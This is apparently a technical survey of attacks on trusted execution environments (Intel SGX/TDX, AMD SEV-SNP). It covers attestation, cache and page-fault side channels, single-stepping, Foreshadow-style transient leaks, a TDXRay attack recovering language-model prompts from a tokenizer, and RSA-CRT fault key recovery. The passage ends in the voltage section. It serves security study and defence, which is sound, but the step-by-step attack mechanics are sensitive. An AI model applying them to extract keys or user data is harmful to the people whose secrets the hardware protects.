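# Side-channel and physical attacks on trusted execution environments

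## What a trusted execution environment promises

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a set of processor features that isolate some code and data from the rest of a machine, including the operator's software. The three most important on servers are Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) and TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). Commercial clouds offer all three. Academic researchers have looked for ways to defeat these designs since Intel released SGX in 2015.

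Trusted execution environments are for people who want to use a computer they do not control. On an ordinary rented server, the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual machines, can read and write everything in a customer's memory. So can the staff who run it and any intruder who takes it over. Encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a processor normally needs the plain data to compute on them. During that computation, the operator can read a hospital's patient records or an AI company's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which anyone who copies them can run). Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai, that cloud providers respond to this concern with background checks, access audits and network segmentation, none of which changes what the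 hypervisor is technically able to do.

Some methods, of which fully homomorphic encryption is the best known, compute on data without decrypting them. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, attributes their limited use to their overhead on general-purpose programs. A TEE has less overhead. The customer still uses the operator's hardware but trusts the processor's manufacturer instead of the operator's software.

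A trusted execution environment needs three mechanisms to protect a customer's data: isolation, memory encryption and attestation. Data are unencrypted in the registers and caches inside the processor package, so the hardware checks each access there and blocks unauthorized software. Without this isolation, the operator could have the processor read out the plain data. When data leave the package for the memory chips (DRAM), an engine in the memory controller encrypts them with a key that the operator's software never holds. Without encryption, a thief could remove the memory modules and read them. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which code it loaded, and it lets a remote customer check that isolation and encryption are switched on. Without attestation, the operator could run the customer's program on an ordinary machine and lie about it.

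The host (the operating system, hypervisor and firmware that run the machine) still controls when the protected program runs, which physical memory it gets and when interrupts arrive. It can therefore stop the program at any time, and neither Intel nor AMD guarantees protection against this.

### One memory cell, read, altered and rolled back

Suppose a protected program keeps an account balance at one address in memory. It writes 100, the customer spends 80, and the program overwrites the 100 with 20.

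Confidentiality means that someone who reads the memory cell holding a customer's balance cannot learn the balance before or after a purchase. Encryption is enough to provide this. Integrity means that the processor detects altered memory. An attacker without the key cannot choose what a changed ciphertext will decrypt to, but can still overwrite the cell, and without integrity the program would use the resulting garbage as the balance. Freshness means that memory returns the value last written, and it is the hardest of the three to provide. An attacker can copy the encrypted cell while the balance is 100, wait for the purchase, and put the copy back so that the customer can spend the 100 again. The old ciphertext decrypts correctly and would pass a simple check for tampering, because the processor produced it for that same address.

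The original SGX met all three with cryptography. As Wilke describes the design, every write uses a new counter value, and the engine attaches a short tag computed from the data and the counter, so an altered cell no longer matches its tag. To detect a rolled-back cell, the engine must also know the current counter value, but there are far too many counters to keep on the chip. Intel left them in ordinary memory and built a tree of check values (a Merkle tree) over them, keeping only the root inside the processor. An attacker who restores an old cell with its old tag and counter still cannot restore the old root.

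The overhead was high. Every read has to check a path through the tree, and every write has to update one. The path gets longer as the amount of protected memory grows, and the tags and tree take up roughly 25% extra space. Intel capped the protected memory at 256 MB, shared by all the enclaves on a machine.

Later designs replace the tree with lighter encryption and rely on access rules to stop the host from overwriting protected memory. AMD (2020), in the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, promises that a virtual machine that wrote value A to location X will later read A there or get an exception. These rules protect integrity and freshness against software attacks with little overhead. But they apply only to requests that go through the processor's checks, so an attacker who reaches the memory chips another way faces only the encryption. Wilke argues that such encryption is enough by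 itself only when the attacker gets a single snapshot of the memory, for example by stealing the memory modules.

### The products and what each one trusts

SGX protects an enclave, a region inside one application. The rest of the application stays outside and calls the enclave at fixed entry points, much as it would call a remote service. According to *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023), an enclave's owner has to trust the enclave's own code, the processor package with its encryption engine, low-level code, and a few special "architectural" enclaves. The owner does not have to trust the operating system, even though the enclave has to go through it for every system call. Keeping the trusted part so small takes work, since developers must sort out which parts of a program are sensitive. In their survey *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as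 the Missing Layer*, Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) warn that a mistake here can leak the data the enclave was meant to protect.

SGX has two quite different versions. The client version, introduced with Intel's sixth-generation Core processors, has the Merkle tree. Intel has since dropped SGX from its chips for personal computers. The server version, introduced in 2021 with the third-generation Xeon Scalable processors, allows enclaves of up to 512 GB per processor socket but lacks cryptographic integrity and freshness. Instead, the hardware keeps an ownership bit for every 64 bytes, which records whether an enclave wrote them last.

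AMD built its protection around the virtual machine. In a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the hardware protects the whole virtual machine, including its operating system, from the host, so a customer can move existing software into it with few changes. SEV, from 2016, gave each virtual machine its own memory encryption key. But whenever the hypervisor took over, the processor saved the virtual machine's registers unencrypted, where the hypervisor could read and change them. SEV-ES (Encrypted State) closed this hole in 2017. For both products, AMD had to assume a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that has bugs but is not malicious, because the host could still overwrite encrypted memory or put old contents back.

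SEV-SNP, whose design AMD published in January 2020, drops it. Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* dates the first supporting processors, the third generation of EPYC, to 2021. The main addition is the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each 4 KB page of memory and the address where the page belongs in the owner's virtual machine. The processor checks the table whenever the host writes to memory and whenever a CVM accesses its private pages. The customer still has to trust AMD's silicon and the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate core on the same chip that runs its own firmware, manages the keys and signs attestations.

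Intel announced TDX in 2021, and Wilke dates its general availability to the fifth generation of Xeon Scalable processors in December 2023. It also protects whole virtual machines, which Intel calls trust domains. The TDX module, Intel software that runs in its own processor mode, sits between them and the hypervisor. TDX can also attach a 28-bit integrity tag to memory, but the tag is stored in DRAM next to the data, so old data restored with its old tag would still pass the check. TDX depends on SGX for attestation. As *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) explains, an SGX enclave signs the statements about trust domains, so a TDX customer inherits any weakness in that part of SGX.

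| Product | Year | What it protects | Cryptographic check on ordinary memory | Trusted code outside the customer's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, client version | 2015 | Enclave | Integrity and freshness | Intel's microcode and architectural enclaves |
| SGX, server version | 2021 | Enclave | None | The same |
| SEV | 2016 | Memory of a virtual machine | None | Secure Processor firmware, and a well-meaning hypervisor |
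| SEV-ES | 2017 | Memory and registers | None | The same |
| SEV-SNP | 2020 (processors 2021) | Memory and registers, with limits on host writes | None | Secure Processor firmware and AMD's microcode |
| TDX | 2021 (general availability 2023) | Memory and registers, with limits on host reads and writes | Integrity optional, no freshness | Intel's microcode, the TDX module and SGX's signing enclave |

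### How a customer checks a machine from afar

The owner of a protected program first sends its starting image to the host unencrypted, so the image must not contain any secrets. The owner sends those last, after attestation. AMD says the purpose of attestation is to delay the decision to trust a virtual machine and to give that decision to its owner.

1. *Measurement.* While the host loads the image, the trusted hardware or firmware computes a cryptographic hash over it. In SEV-SNP each step hashes the previous result together with the next page's contents, address and permissions, so a single changed byte, or the same pages in another order, gives a different final value. This value is the measurement.
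2. *Request.* The owner sends a random number to the running program. The program creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the hardware for a report that includes the measurement, the versions of the trusted firmware, and a short field of the program's own choosing. Into that field it puts a hash of the random number and its public key.
3. *Signature.* The hardware signs the report, and the secret behind that signature is the attestation key. On AMD's processors it is the VCEK (Versioned Chip Endorsement Key), which the Secure Processor derives from secrets fused into the chip at manufacture and from the firmware versions, so that new firmware produces a new key. On Intel's, a "quoting" enclave signs the report, and a key specific to that processor, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), vouches for the quoting enclave.
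4. *Certificate chain.* The verifier, who is the owner or somebody acting for the owner, follows the signature back to the vendor. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the certificate of the individual chip's VCEK. Intel's chain ends in the Intel SGX Root CA, and Fortanix, a company that sells confidential-computing software, notes that TDX uses the same root in spite of the name.
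5. *Appraisal.* A valid signature shows only that the report came from real hardware of the right make. The verifier still has to compare the measurement with the expected one, make sure that debugging is off, look for the random number, and reject firmware too old to be safe.
6. *Release.* If everything fits, the owner encrypts the secret, for instance the key to a disk full of data, with the public key that the report vouches for. Only the program inside the TEE holds the matching private key.

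The customer therefore relies on one signature when sending a secret. Anyone who obtains an attestation key that verifiers still accept can sign a report for a program running outside a TEE, and the customer will send the secret to that program.

Even a genuine report does not show whether the code is trustworthy. Asad and colleagues stress that a measurement only identifies the code, so a program with a backdoor has a measurement like any other. The report also does not show what has happened to the program since launch, or whether information is leaking through a side channel.

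The version check in step 5 lets a vendor recover from a mistake. A TEE's trusted computing base (TCB) is everything its security depends on. In TCB recovery, the vendor patches trusted components and lets verifiers reject machines that lack the patch. AMD's verifiers set a minimum firmware version. Intel publishes a signed list of current and outdated versions, and its *Platform Security Guidance* gives the timetable. For the TDX flaws that Intel disclosed in February 2026, verifiers who request "early" data have been able to identify unpatched machines since February 10, 2026. Verifiers who keep the default setting get the same data on February 10, 2027, so they can go on accepting machines with publicly known flaws for up to a year. Intel explains the delay by saying that if machines became "out of date" immediately, a large share of a service's users could lose access before they had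 time to update.

Recovery also depends on the unchangeable part of the TCB being sound. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, describes this part as securing updates to the changeable part. New firmware can repair old firmware this way, but it is much less clear what it could do about a flaw in the unchangeable part.

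### Attackers, attacks and the vendors' claims

A design's threat model is the list of attackers and powers it claims to withstand and those it excludes. Four kinds of attacker cover nearly everything in the rest of this report. A remote attacker can only send messages to the protected program over a network. A co-tenant rents another virtual machine, or runs another program, on the same physical server. A privileged host attacker, who may be the operator or an intruder, controls the operating system, hypervisor or firmware. A physical attacker can open the case and touch the hardware.

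A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or memory traffic, that reveals a secret. In the Consortium's simple example from elliptic-curve cryptography, a program works through a secret number bit by bit, doing a "doubling" for each bit and an extra "addition" whenever the bit is 1. The addition takes time and power, so anyone who can measure the processor's power use closely enough can work out the number without decrypting anything. A privileged host can make such measurements far more easily than a co-tenant, because it can pause the program at will and keep other activity from interfering.

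In a fault attack, the attacker makes the processor produce a wrong result, for example by lowering its voltage, and then exploits that result. In a bus attack, the attacker observes or alters traffic on the wires between the processor and its memory modules. Firmware flaws are programming mistakes in code that everybody has to trust, such as the Secure Processor's firmware or the TDX module.

A TEE adds little protection against the remote attacker. An exploitable bug in the protected program is still exploitable inside a TEE, and the vendors leave such bugs to the customer. TEEs are meant to protect against the co-tenant and the privileged host, and SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all claim to prevent both from directly reading protected data or silently changing it. SEV and SEV-ES never claimed this much protection against a malicious host.

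The promised protection does not cover every software attack, though. AMD's white paper says that no hardware mechanism specifically prevents attacks through shared structures such as caches, and advises programmers to write sensitive code so that it does not leak information. Michaud and colleagues report that SGX's threat model also excludes side channels. Intel has partly moved away from that position with TDX, which has a built-in defence against single-stepping, an attack in which the host interrupts a program after every instruction to follow its path.

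Whether a trusted execution environment promises protection against someone with physical access to the machine depends on the attack. AMD claims protection against "cold boot" attacks, in which a thief removes the memory modules, often chilled so that they hold their contents longer, and reads them elsewhere. It excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine. AMD's security bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* offers no mitigation for an attack that needs access to the motherboard, because AMD considers that out of scope too. Michaud and colleagues describe a broader claim for SGX, under which the attacker may control certain hardware components but cannot breach the processor package. The Consortium's threat model includes bus monitoring and excludes only long-term or invasive work on the chip, so the industry's common definition covers attacks that AMD's product does not.

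AMD's exclusion puts the customer in an odd position, because the company that runs the hypervisor in a cloud usually also owns the building. As Asad and colleagues point out, the customer trusts that company to look after the hardware while distrusting it as the operator of the software. That may be reasonable if the worry is a hacked hypervisor or a curious administrator. The customer's position is weaker if the company itself, or a government with power over it, wants the data. The Consortium aims to make the operator's route to the data no longer "economically or logically viable", but it grants that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh those costs differently.

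## Secrets leaked through caches and speculative execution

An enclave or a confidential virtual machine runs on the same cores as the host's software, and its data pass through the same caches. These shared parts behave slightly differently depending on what the protected program is doing, and a host can measure the difference even if the hardware blocks every attempt to read the program's memory. Usually the attacker has to infer the secret from these measurements. But Foreshadow, in 2018, and several later attacks exploited flaws in Intel's processors to get the protected data directly.

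### Page faults

Page tables translate the addresses a program uses into physical memory locations, one page (usually 4 KB) at a time. On SGX the operating system manages these tables, and on SEV-SNP the hypervisor manages a second layer of them. If the host withdraws permission for a page, the program's next access to it causes a page fault. The processor then hands control to the host, revealing which page the program tried to access. The host restores the permission and waits for the next fault. Researchers call this a controlled-channel attack. It avoids the noise of timing measurements because a fault either happens or does not.

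*Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel* repeats two examples from the paper that introduced the page-fault attack. In the first, a program greets men with one function and women with another, and the functions are on different pages. The host removes access to both pages and learns the user's sex from which page faults first. In the second, several functions share a page, but the order of the faults still shows which chain of calls the program followed. Wilke notes that the original researchers also used the attack on ordinary software, learning about the pictures that an image decoder was processing.

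On TDX, the host cannot edit a trust domain's page tables, because the TDX module keeps them. But a host sometimes has to move memory, for instance to migrate a running virtual machine to another server, so the module lets it block and unblock ranges of pages. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) uses this feature for a controlled-channel attack. The hypervisor blocks a set of pages and resumes the trust domain. When the trust domain touches one of them, the module reports the fault to the hypervisor, which records the page, unblocks it, and blocks it again once the program moves on to another. This produces the same ordered list of pages that an attacker gets on SGX. The paper adds that AMD explicitly excludes such monitoring from what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent.

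### Cache timing

Because a page can hold a lot of code, caches can reveal a victim's memory accesses in finer detail than pages can. A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor that keeps copies of recently used data in lines of 64 bytes, so each 4 KB page has 64 lines. Reading a line from the cache is faster than fetching it from DRAM. In the simplest attack, Flush+Reload, the attacker removes a shared line from the cache, lets the victim run, and then times a read of that line. A fast read means the victim has used the line in the meantime.

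When the host tries to read a trust domain's private memory, TDX returns a fixed pattern instead of the data. Hornetz and colleagues found that the time this read takes still depends on whether the trust domain has accessed the same cache line. The read took about 350 clock cycles if the trust domain had not touched the line. On the newest of the three Xeon generations they tested, it took over 150 cycles longer if the trust domain had read the line, and longer again if it had written to it. They also found a version of the attack that needs no clock and instead uses a hardware transaction, a group of memory accesses that the processor either completes together or cancels. The processor cancels a transaction that reads the line if the trust domain has that line in the core's first-level cache.

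The usual benchmark for such attacks is an old implementation of the AES cipher that reads from precomputed tables. Which entries it reads depends on the plaintext and the key, so the cache lines it accesses reveal parts of the key. Hornetz and colleagues used the transaction method to recover part of the first key byte in all 1,000 trials. Each trial took 89 milliseconds on average, with 100 encryptions for each plaintext value. Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues had already recovered a full key from 8,986 encryptions in *TDXploit* (2025) by timing the instruction that flushes a cache line. The widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL disables this AES implementation by default, so the results mostly show how precisely a host can watch a trust domain.

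### One instruction at a time

Single-stepping relies on the timer that interrupts running programs. The host sets it to go off almost immediately after a protected program resumes, so that the program executes only one instruction before it stops again. SGX-Step, an open-source framework, made this a standard technique against SGX. *SEV-Step* (2023) did the same for AMD's confidential virtual machines.

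Single-stepping makes the other measurements much more precise, since the attacker can inspect the cache between any two instructions. The instruction count alone can also be useful. Suppose a program does extra work whenever a secret bit is 1, and all the code involved is on one page. The attacker can't tell from page faults whether the program did the extra work, but can tell from the number of instructions executed between two faults.

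The three products' defences differ considerably. For SGX, Intel and academic researchers developed AEX-Notify, released in 2022, which lets an enclave run its own handler after an interruption. The handler preloads the next instruction, which then runs too quickly for the timer to interrupt it reliably. However, the enclave's software has to use the handler, and according to *Obelix* (2025), not all older processors get AEX-Notify. AMD has nothing comparable. *SEV-Step* points out that AMD's design has no trusted layer between the hypervisor and the virtual machine, and two years later *Obelix* still found no proposed countermeasure.

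TDX has such a layer, the TDX module, which receives every interrupt first and checks whether the host is single-stepping. According to *TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024), the module treats an interruption as harmless if the program has advanced by more than twice the length of the longest possible instruction, or if at least 4,096 ticks of the processor's clock counter have passed. Otherwise, it blocks further interrupts and runs a random number of instructions, between 1 and 32, before reporting the interrupt to the hypervisor. This is meant to hide from the hypervisor how far the program has got.

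Wilke and colleagues defeated the time test by slowing the processor down. The host can set the core's speed, but the clock counter ticks at a constant rate regardless. They lowered the core from its base frequency of 2,800 MHz to 800 MHz, so that entering the trust domain, executing one instruction and leaving again took more than 4,096 ticks and did not trigger the module's detection. In a test of 1,260,000 instructions, they never skipped one. The program did not advance in 0.8% of the attempts, but they could detect and discard those.

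The StumbleStepping attack deliberately triggers Intel TDX's defence against single-stepping, which runs a random number of instructions to hide the program's progress. The TDX module enters the trust domain once for each instruction, and every entry accesses a data structure that describes the virtual processor. The structure's contents are encrypted, but an attacker can monitor the cache from a second core and count the accesses, which reveals how many instructions were executed.

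To see what an instruction count is worth, Wilke and colleagues attacked ECDSA, a common digital signature scheme. The signer has a long-term private key *d* and picks a new random number *k*, called a nonce, for each message. The second half of the signature is

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r*·*d*) mod *n*

where *h* is a hash of the message, *r* is the first half of the signature, and *n* is a fixed public number that belongs to the chosen elliptic curve. Anyone who knows the message and its signature has *h*, *r* and *s*. Learning *k* once is therefore enough to solve for *d*. A few bits of *k* from each of many signatures are often enough as well, with a technique called lattice reduction.

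The bits leaked when OpenSSL and wolfSSL generated the nonce *k* by drawing a random number longer than *n* and taking the remainder after dividing by *n*. As in long division by hand, the code estimates a digit and lowers the estimate if it is too high. The number of corrections depends on the leading bits of *k*. In wolfSSL, with a 160-bit curve called secp160r1, the division usually took 178 instructions. About 1.5 times in 100,000, it needed an extra correction and took at least 230 instructions, and in those cases the top 15 bits of *k* were all 1.

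| | wolfSSL, curve secp160r1 | OpenSSL, curve brainpoolP224r1 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | StumbleStepping | Single-stepping |
| Bits of *k* leaked by a useful signature | 15 | 7 |
| Useful signatures needed | 12 | 33 |
| Signatures observed | 700,000 | 170,000 |
| Time to collect them | 56 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Time to compute the key | 1.7 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

The conditions favoured the attacker. The victim program signed on request and gave the attacker the library's location in memory, which a real attacker would have to find from access patterns. Both curves are unusually leaky, and the same approach failed on a 384-bit curve that leaked 3.5 bits. However, other researchers had noticed this leak years earlier and dismissed it as negligible. It became a way to steal keys once attackers could count instructions inside a trust domain, and people may well have dismissed other leaks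 for the same reason.

In response to *TDXDown* (2024), Intel accepted that the single-stepping attack violates the purpose of the countermeasure, but called the countermeasure a "defense-in-depth" feature, an extra layer on which security should not depend. Version 1.5.06 of the TDX module stopped all the single-stepping attacks known at the time. For StumbleStepping, Intel declined to change the module and referred developers to its guidance on writing safer software.

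*TDXploit*, by Rauscher and colleagues, defeated this repair in August 2025. The attackers run their own trust domain on the same machine and use it to recover the internal state of Intel's defence, which lets them predict and steer what the defence does. Their accuracy was above 99.99% at one step every 3.7 milliseconds, better than they could achieve with no defence at all. Combined with their cache attack, this recovered the secret used to generate one-time login codes from a single run of the victim program.

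### What constant-time code prevents

The standard remedy is constant-time code, in which neither the path through the program nor the addresses it accesses may vary with secret data. The name is slightly misleading, since taking the same time is not enough. When a secret determines which table entry is needed, a constant-time program reads the whole table and keeps only that entry. A host that records every page, cache line and instruction the program uses then obtains the same record whatever the secret is.

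These properties defeat known side-channel attacks that infer a secret from a program's behaviour, except where a host can see encrypted memory change, as on SEV-SNP. There, even constant-time code can leak secrets through the ciphertext. The properties also do not stop attacks like Foreshadow, which read the data directly, regardless of how the program behaves. Wilke and colleagues' claim that they defeat all known side-channel attacks is therefore too broad.

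Constant-time code is also hard to write. The wolfSSL version that leaked its nonces was supposed to have constant-time arithmetic, and comments in OpenSSL's source mentioned a constant-time division that nobody had implemented. Four other libraries that Wilke and colleagues examined avoided the problem more simply, by drawing a new random number whenever the first was too large. Cryptographic libraries are small and their developers think about side channels, but Wilke considers it infeasible to rewrite all the software in a virtual machine this way.

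The vendors nevertheless leave the problem to software. When researchers reported T-Time, another timing attack on TDX, the maintainers of the vulnerable libraries issued fixes, but *T-time attack analysis* quotes Intel as replying "no further actions required". OpenSSL acknowledged the nonce leak, but it does not assign official vulnerability numbers to side channels that work only from the same physical machine, even though a confidential virtual machine's attacker is always on that machine.

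### Foreshadow

A modern processor starts later instructions before earlier ones have finished. If an earlier instruction was not allowed, the processor throws away the results of the ones after it. This discarded work is called transient execution. Its results never reach the program, but it can change what is in the cache, and the processor does not undo that. Meltdown, disclosed in January 2018, used this to read the operating system's memory from an ordinary program. It failed on SGX because an outside program that reads enclave memory gets a dummy value with all bits set instead of a fault, which leaves the transient instructions with nothing secret to work with.

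In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018) showed how to bypass the dummy value. The attack recovers one byte at a time. Two teams discovered the flaw independently and reported it to Intel within three weeks of each other.

1. *Bring the secret into the first-level cache.* The flaw exposes only data that are in this cache, where they are unencrypted. The enclave may put them there by running. A malicious operating system can also do it alone, by moving a page of the enclave out to ordinary memory and back. The instruction that brings the page back decrypts all 4 KB of it and leaves the plain data in the cache.
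2. *Clear the "present" bit.* Each entry in a page table has a bit saying whether the page is in memory at all. The attacker clears it for the enclave's page. The processor checks this bit before it applies SGX's rule about dummy values, so the access now ends in a page fault and the rule never comes into play.
3. *Read the byte transiently.* The attacker's program reads the secret address. The entry is invalid, but the processor takes the physical address from it anyway and fetches the matching data from the first-level cache. Before the fault takes effect, the following instructions use the secret byte to choose one of 256 slots in an array that belongs to the attacker, and load that slot.
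4. *Find the trace.* The processor raises the fault and discards the results, but the chosen slot is still in the cache. The attacker times a read of every slot. If slot 83 is fast and the others are slow, the byte was 83.

The slots are 4 KB apart so that the processor's prefetching of nearby data does not distort the result. An attacker who repeats the steps can read the whole enclave. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) explains that an attacker who controls the operating system can also use SGX-Step to pause the victim at any point and obtain the contents of its registers. The basic attack worked from an ordinary program without control of the operating system, so SGX also could not protect an enclave from another tenant of the same machine.

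Earlier attacks on SGX relied on a weakness in the victim's code. Foreshadow worked on enclaves with flawless code, including Intel's own, even when they were not running. The researchers extracted the key an enclave uses to encrypt data for storage on disk, and could then alter the stored data without the enclave detecting the change. They also extracted the machine's attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave and used it to sign statements about code running outside SGX, which a remote party accepted.

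Foreshadow affected all of Intel's Core processors with SGX at the time, the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations, but not its low-power Atom chips. While investigating the report, Intel found related flaws that let one virtual machine read data belonging to another or to the hypervisor. The fixes combined operating system and hypervisor updates with new microcode, instructions inside the processor that a vendor can replace after sale. The new microcode clears the first-level cache when the processor leaves an enclave. According to an Intel statement reproduced on WordDisk, a copy of Wikipedia, the first hardware fix came in Cascade Lake, the next generation of Xeon processors.

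### Other buffers, same kind of leak

ZombieLoad (Schwarz et al., 2019) and RIDL (van Schaik et al., 2019) showed that data also leak from the fill buffers, which briefly hold lines on their way into the first-level cache. A faulting load could transiently pick up an old value left in a buffer. Unlike Foreshadow, these attacks don't let the attacker choose the address to read. The attacker gets samples of whatever other programs on the same core have just loaded or stored, and has to search them for something recognizable, such as part of a key.

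Intel responded by overwriting the buffers whenever the processor switches between programs. In 2020, van Schaik and colleagues bypassed this defense with CacheOut, which forced data out of the first-level cache and through the fill buffer after the buffer had been overwritten. The attacker also regained some control over what leaked by choosing which data to force out. SGAxe, by several of the same researchers, applied the technique to Intel's quoting enclave and extracted attestation keys from machines with all the updates then available.

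Load Value Injection, also from 2020, works in the opposite direction. Van Bulck, Moghimi and colleagues placed their own value in a buffer and made a load inside the victim enclave receive it. The enclave briefly computed with that value, for example by using it as an address, and its next operations left traces of its secrets in the cache.

ÆPIC Leak, which Borrello and colleagues published in 2022, reads leftover data directly, without transient execution or timing. On Intel's Ice Lake generation, an ordinary read of certain undefined registers in the interrupt controller returned old data from the queue between the second- and third-level caches. The attacker needs administrator rights, which a server's operator has by definition. The attack again yielded SGX attestation keys.

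Downfall (Moghimi, 2023) exploits the "gather" instruction, which collects values scattered around memory. While executing, gather could transiently pass on old contents of a vector register buffer shared by programs on the same core. The flaw affected sixth- to eleventh-generation Core processors and Xeons of the same period, but not Sapphire Rapids, the first Xeon generation with TDX.

| Attack | Year | Repair for processors already sold | Cost or remaining gap |
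|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 2018 | Microcode, operating systems and hypervisors | A program on the same core's second thread can still share the cache while the enclave runs |
| ZombieLoad, RIDL | 2019 | Microcode and operating systems overwrite buffers | Full protection requires switching off the second thread of each core |
| CacheOut, SGAxe | 2020 | Microcode and new attestation keys | Machines without the update remain exposed |
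| Load Value Injection | 2020 | Compilers insert barriers after loads | Enclave code 2 to 19 times slower, by the researchers' measurements |
| ÆPIC Leak | 2022 | Microcode and changes to Intel's SGX software kit | Enclaves must be rebuilt to use the software changes |
| Downfall | 2023 | Microcode restricts "gather" | Up to 50% slower for some programs, according to Intel |

Intel could repair most of these flaws with microcode within months, and SGX would hardly have survived 2018 without those updates. Hardware repairs did not stop new attacks. Cascade Lake had a hardware repair for Foreshadow, but a ZombieLoad variant published in November 2019 worked on those processors. Ice Lake then had its own flaw, which ÆPIC Leak exploited, and was still vulnerable to Downfall. Each repair closed one path, and researchers kept finding old data in parts of the processor that nobody had thought to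 clear. Three of the attacks also exposed attestation keys, so Intel had to restore trust in the keys as well as patch the machines.

### Current machines

The 2025 and 2026 attacks on TDX described above all infer secrets from behaviour. Current TDX processors do not have the flaw that Foreshadow exploited, and neither *TDXploit* nor *TDXRay* reads a trust domain's memory directly. *TDXRay*'s attack on a language model shows most clearly how much a host can learn without reading that memory.

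Before a language model can process a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into short pieces and replaces each with a number, which it looks up in a large table in memory. A public formula assigns each piece to one of several thousand lists in the table, and the tokenizer searches that list until it finds the piece. The memory locations it visits therefore depend on the words in the prompt. The tokenizer normally runs on the CPU, so moving the model to a protected graphics processor does not hide these memory accesses.

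Hornetz and colleagues attacked llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, inside a trust domain. The attacker first has to find where the entries of the tokenizer's table are in memory. For Meta's Llama 3.2, the 128,256 entries were spread over 2,175 pages, and the researchers located them all in about six hours by sending prepared prompts and watching which pages the program accessed. The entries stay in place until the program restarts. The attacker can then combine page faults and cache measurements to see which entries the tokenizer visits for any user's prompt. The raw record contains many fragments and false starts, so the researchers used another language model to pick out the original text.

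They tested this on 500 single-sentence questions, each of which the victim processed once. On average, the recovered text was 91.5% similar to the original with Llama 3.2 and 94.2% with Google's Gemma 3, and it was perfect for 287 and 316 questions, respectively. They also used invented customer profiles as prompts, and recovered complete credit card details from 79.2% of them with Llama 3.2 and 93.6% with Gemma 3. Under attack, tokenizing a question took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama 3.2 and 346 with Gemma 3, which a user would barely notice.

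The experiments used conditions that favored the attacker: a virtual machine with one processor core, small models, fixed clock speeds and, for the accuracy tests, a table whose location was already known. The attack in this form would also fail against a company that used its own secret vocabulary, though Hornetz and colleagues consider that rare. The result still seems relevant outside the laboratory because a cloud operator controls most of these conditions. The attack needs only the vocabulary and does not reveal the model's weights, since the trace shows only which addresses the tokenizer accessed.

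A constant-time tokenizer would prevent this leak. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the table with one whose lookups all look the same to an observer. This made lookups 52 to 369 times slower, but each still took only microseconds, so for short prompts the delay is small compared with the time the model needs to answer. This change protects only the tokenizer, and they argue that a general fix requires changes to the hardware. One such change is to let the cache hold the host's and the trust domain's versions of a line side by side, so that a read by one never disturbs the other. They also propose letting customers who do not need live migration switch off the calls that block pages, which TDX does not currently allow. For SEV-SNP, they point to SNPeek, concurrent work on the same kind of leak. On that platform, the hypervisor can withdraw page permissions without going through a trusted module.

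## Attacks that make protected code compute wrongly

Unlike a host that watches page faults or times the cache, the attacker in a fault attack changes the protected program's results. This breaks the integrity of the computation, and often its confidentiality too, because a wrong result can depend on a secret in a way that the correct result does not. For example, cryptographers design signature schemes so that a correct signature reveals nothing useful about the private key, but this guarantee does not cover incorrect signatures. Other faults reveal nothing by themselves but change a decision. A fault might make a login program accept a wrong password, for instance, and the attacker can then read the data directly.

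### How one wrong signature reveals a key

In the RSA signature scheme, the signer picks two secret primes and publishes their product *N* and a second number *e*. A real *N* often has 2,048 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find the primes from it. In a toy example with the primes 11 and 13, *N* is 143. If *e* is 7, the matching private exponent is 103. To sign the message 5, the signer computes 5¹⁰³ mod 143 = 125. Anyone can check the signature by computing 125⁷ mod 143 and getting 5.

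Many programs use a shortcut called RSA-CRT, after the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about four times faster. The signer knows the two primes, so the program does the calculation once modulo 11, which gives 4, and once modulo 13, which gives 8. It then combines the two results to get 125, the only number below 143 that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11 and 8 when divided by 13.

Now suppose a fault hits the half modulo 13, and the processor gets 9 instead of 8. The combined signature is 48. An attacker who knows the message and the public key can compute

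48⁷ mod 143 = 126

gcd(126 − 5, 143) = gcd(121, 143) = 11

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. The half modulo 11 was correct, so 126 and 5 still agree modulo 11, and their difference is a multiple of 11. The other half was wrong, so the difference is not a multiple of 13. The greatest common divisor is therefore exactly one of the secret primes, and dividing 143 by it gives the other. Computing a greatest common divisor is fast even for numbers with thousands of bits, so a single faulty signature gives away the whole key.

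This version, known as Lenstra's attack, requires the attacker to know the message. The Bellcore attack instead requires a correct and a faulty signature on the same message, which the attacker need not know. In this example, gcd(125 − 48, 143) = gcd(77, 143) = 11, which is one of the two primes. Both versions work regardless of the type of error, provided it affects only one half of the computation. If the fault corrupts both halves, the difference is usually a multiple of neither prime, and the attacker learns nothing.

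The signer can prevent both attacks by checking each signature before releasing it. The check takes little computation when *e* is small, and some libraries do it by default. But it protects only RSA, and the processor can also get other multiplications wrong.

### Lowering the voltage from software

A processor's circuits switch more slowly at a lower voltage. If the voltage is too low for the clock speed, a long calculation may not finish before the processor takes the result, and some bits come out wrong. Intel's Core processors had an undocumented control register that let administrator software lower the voltage to save power and reduce heat. All the cores share one voltage, so a host could lower it from one core while an enclave ran on another.

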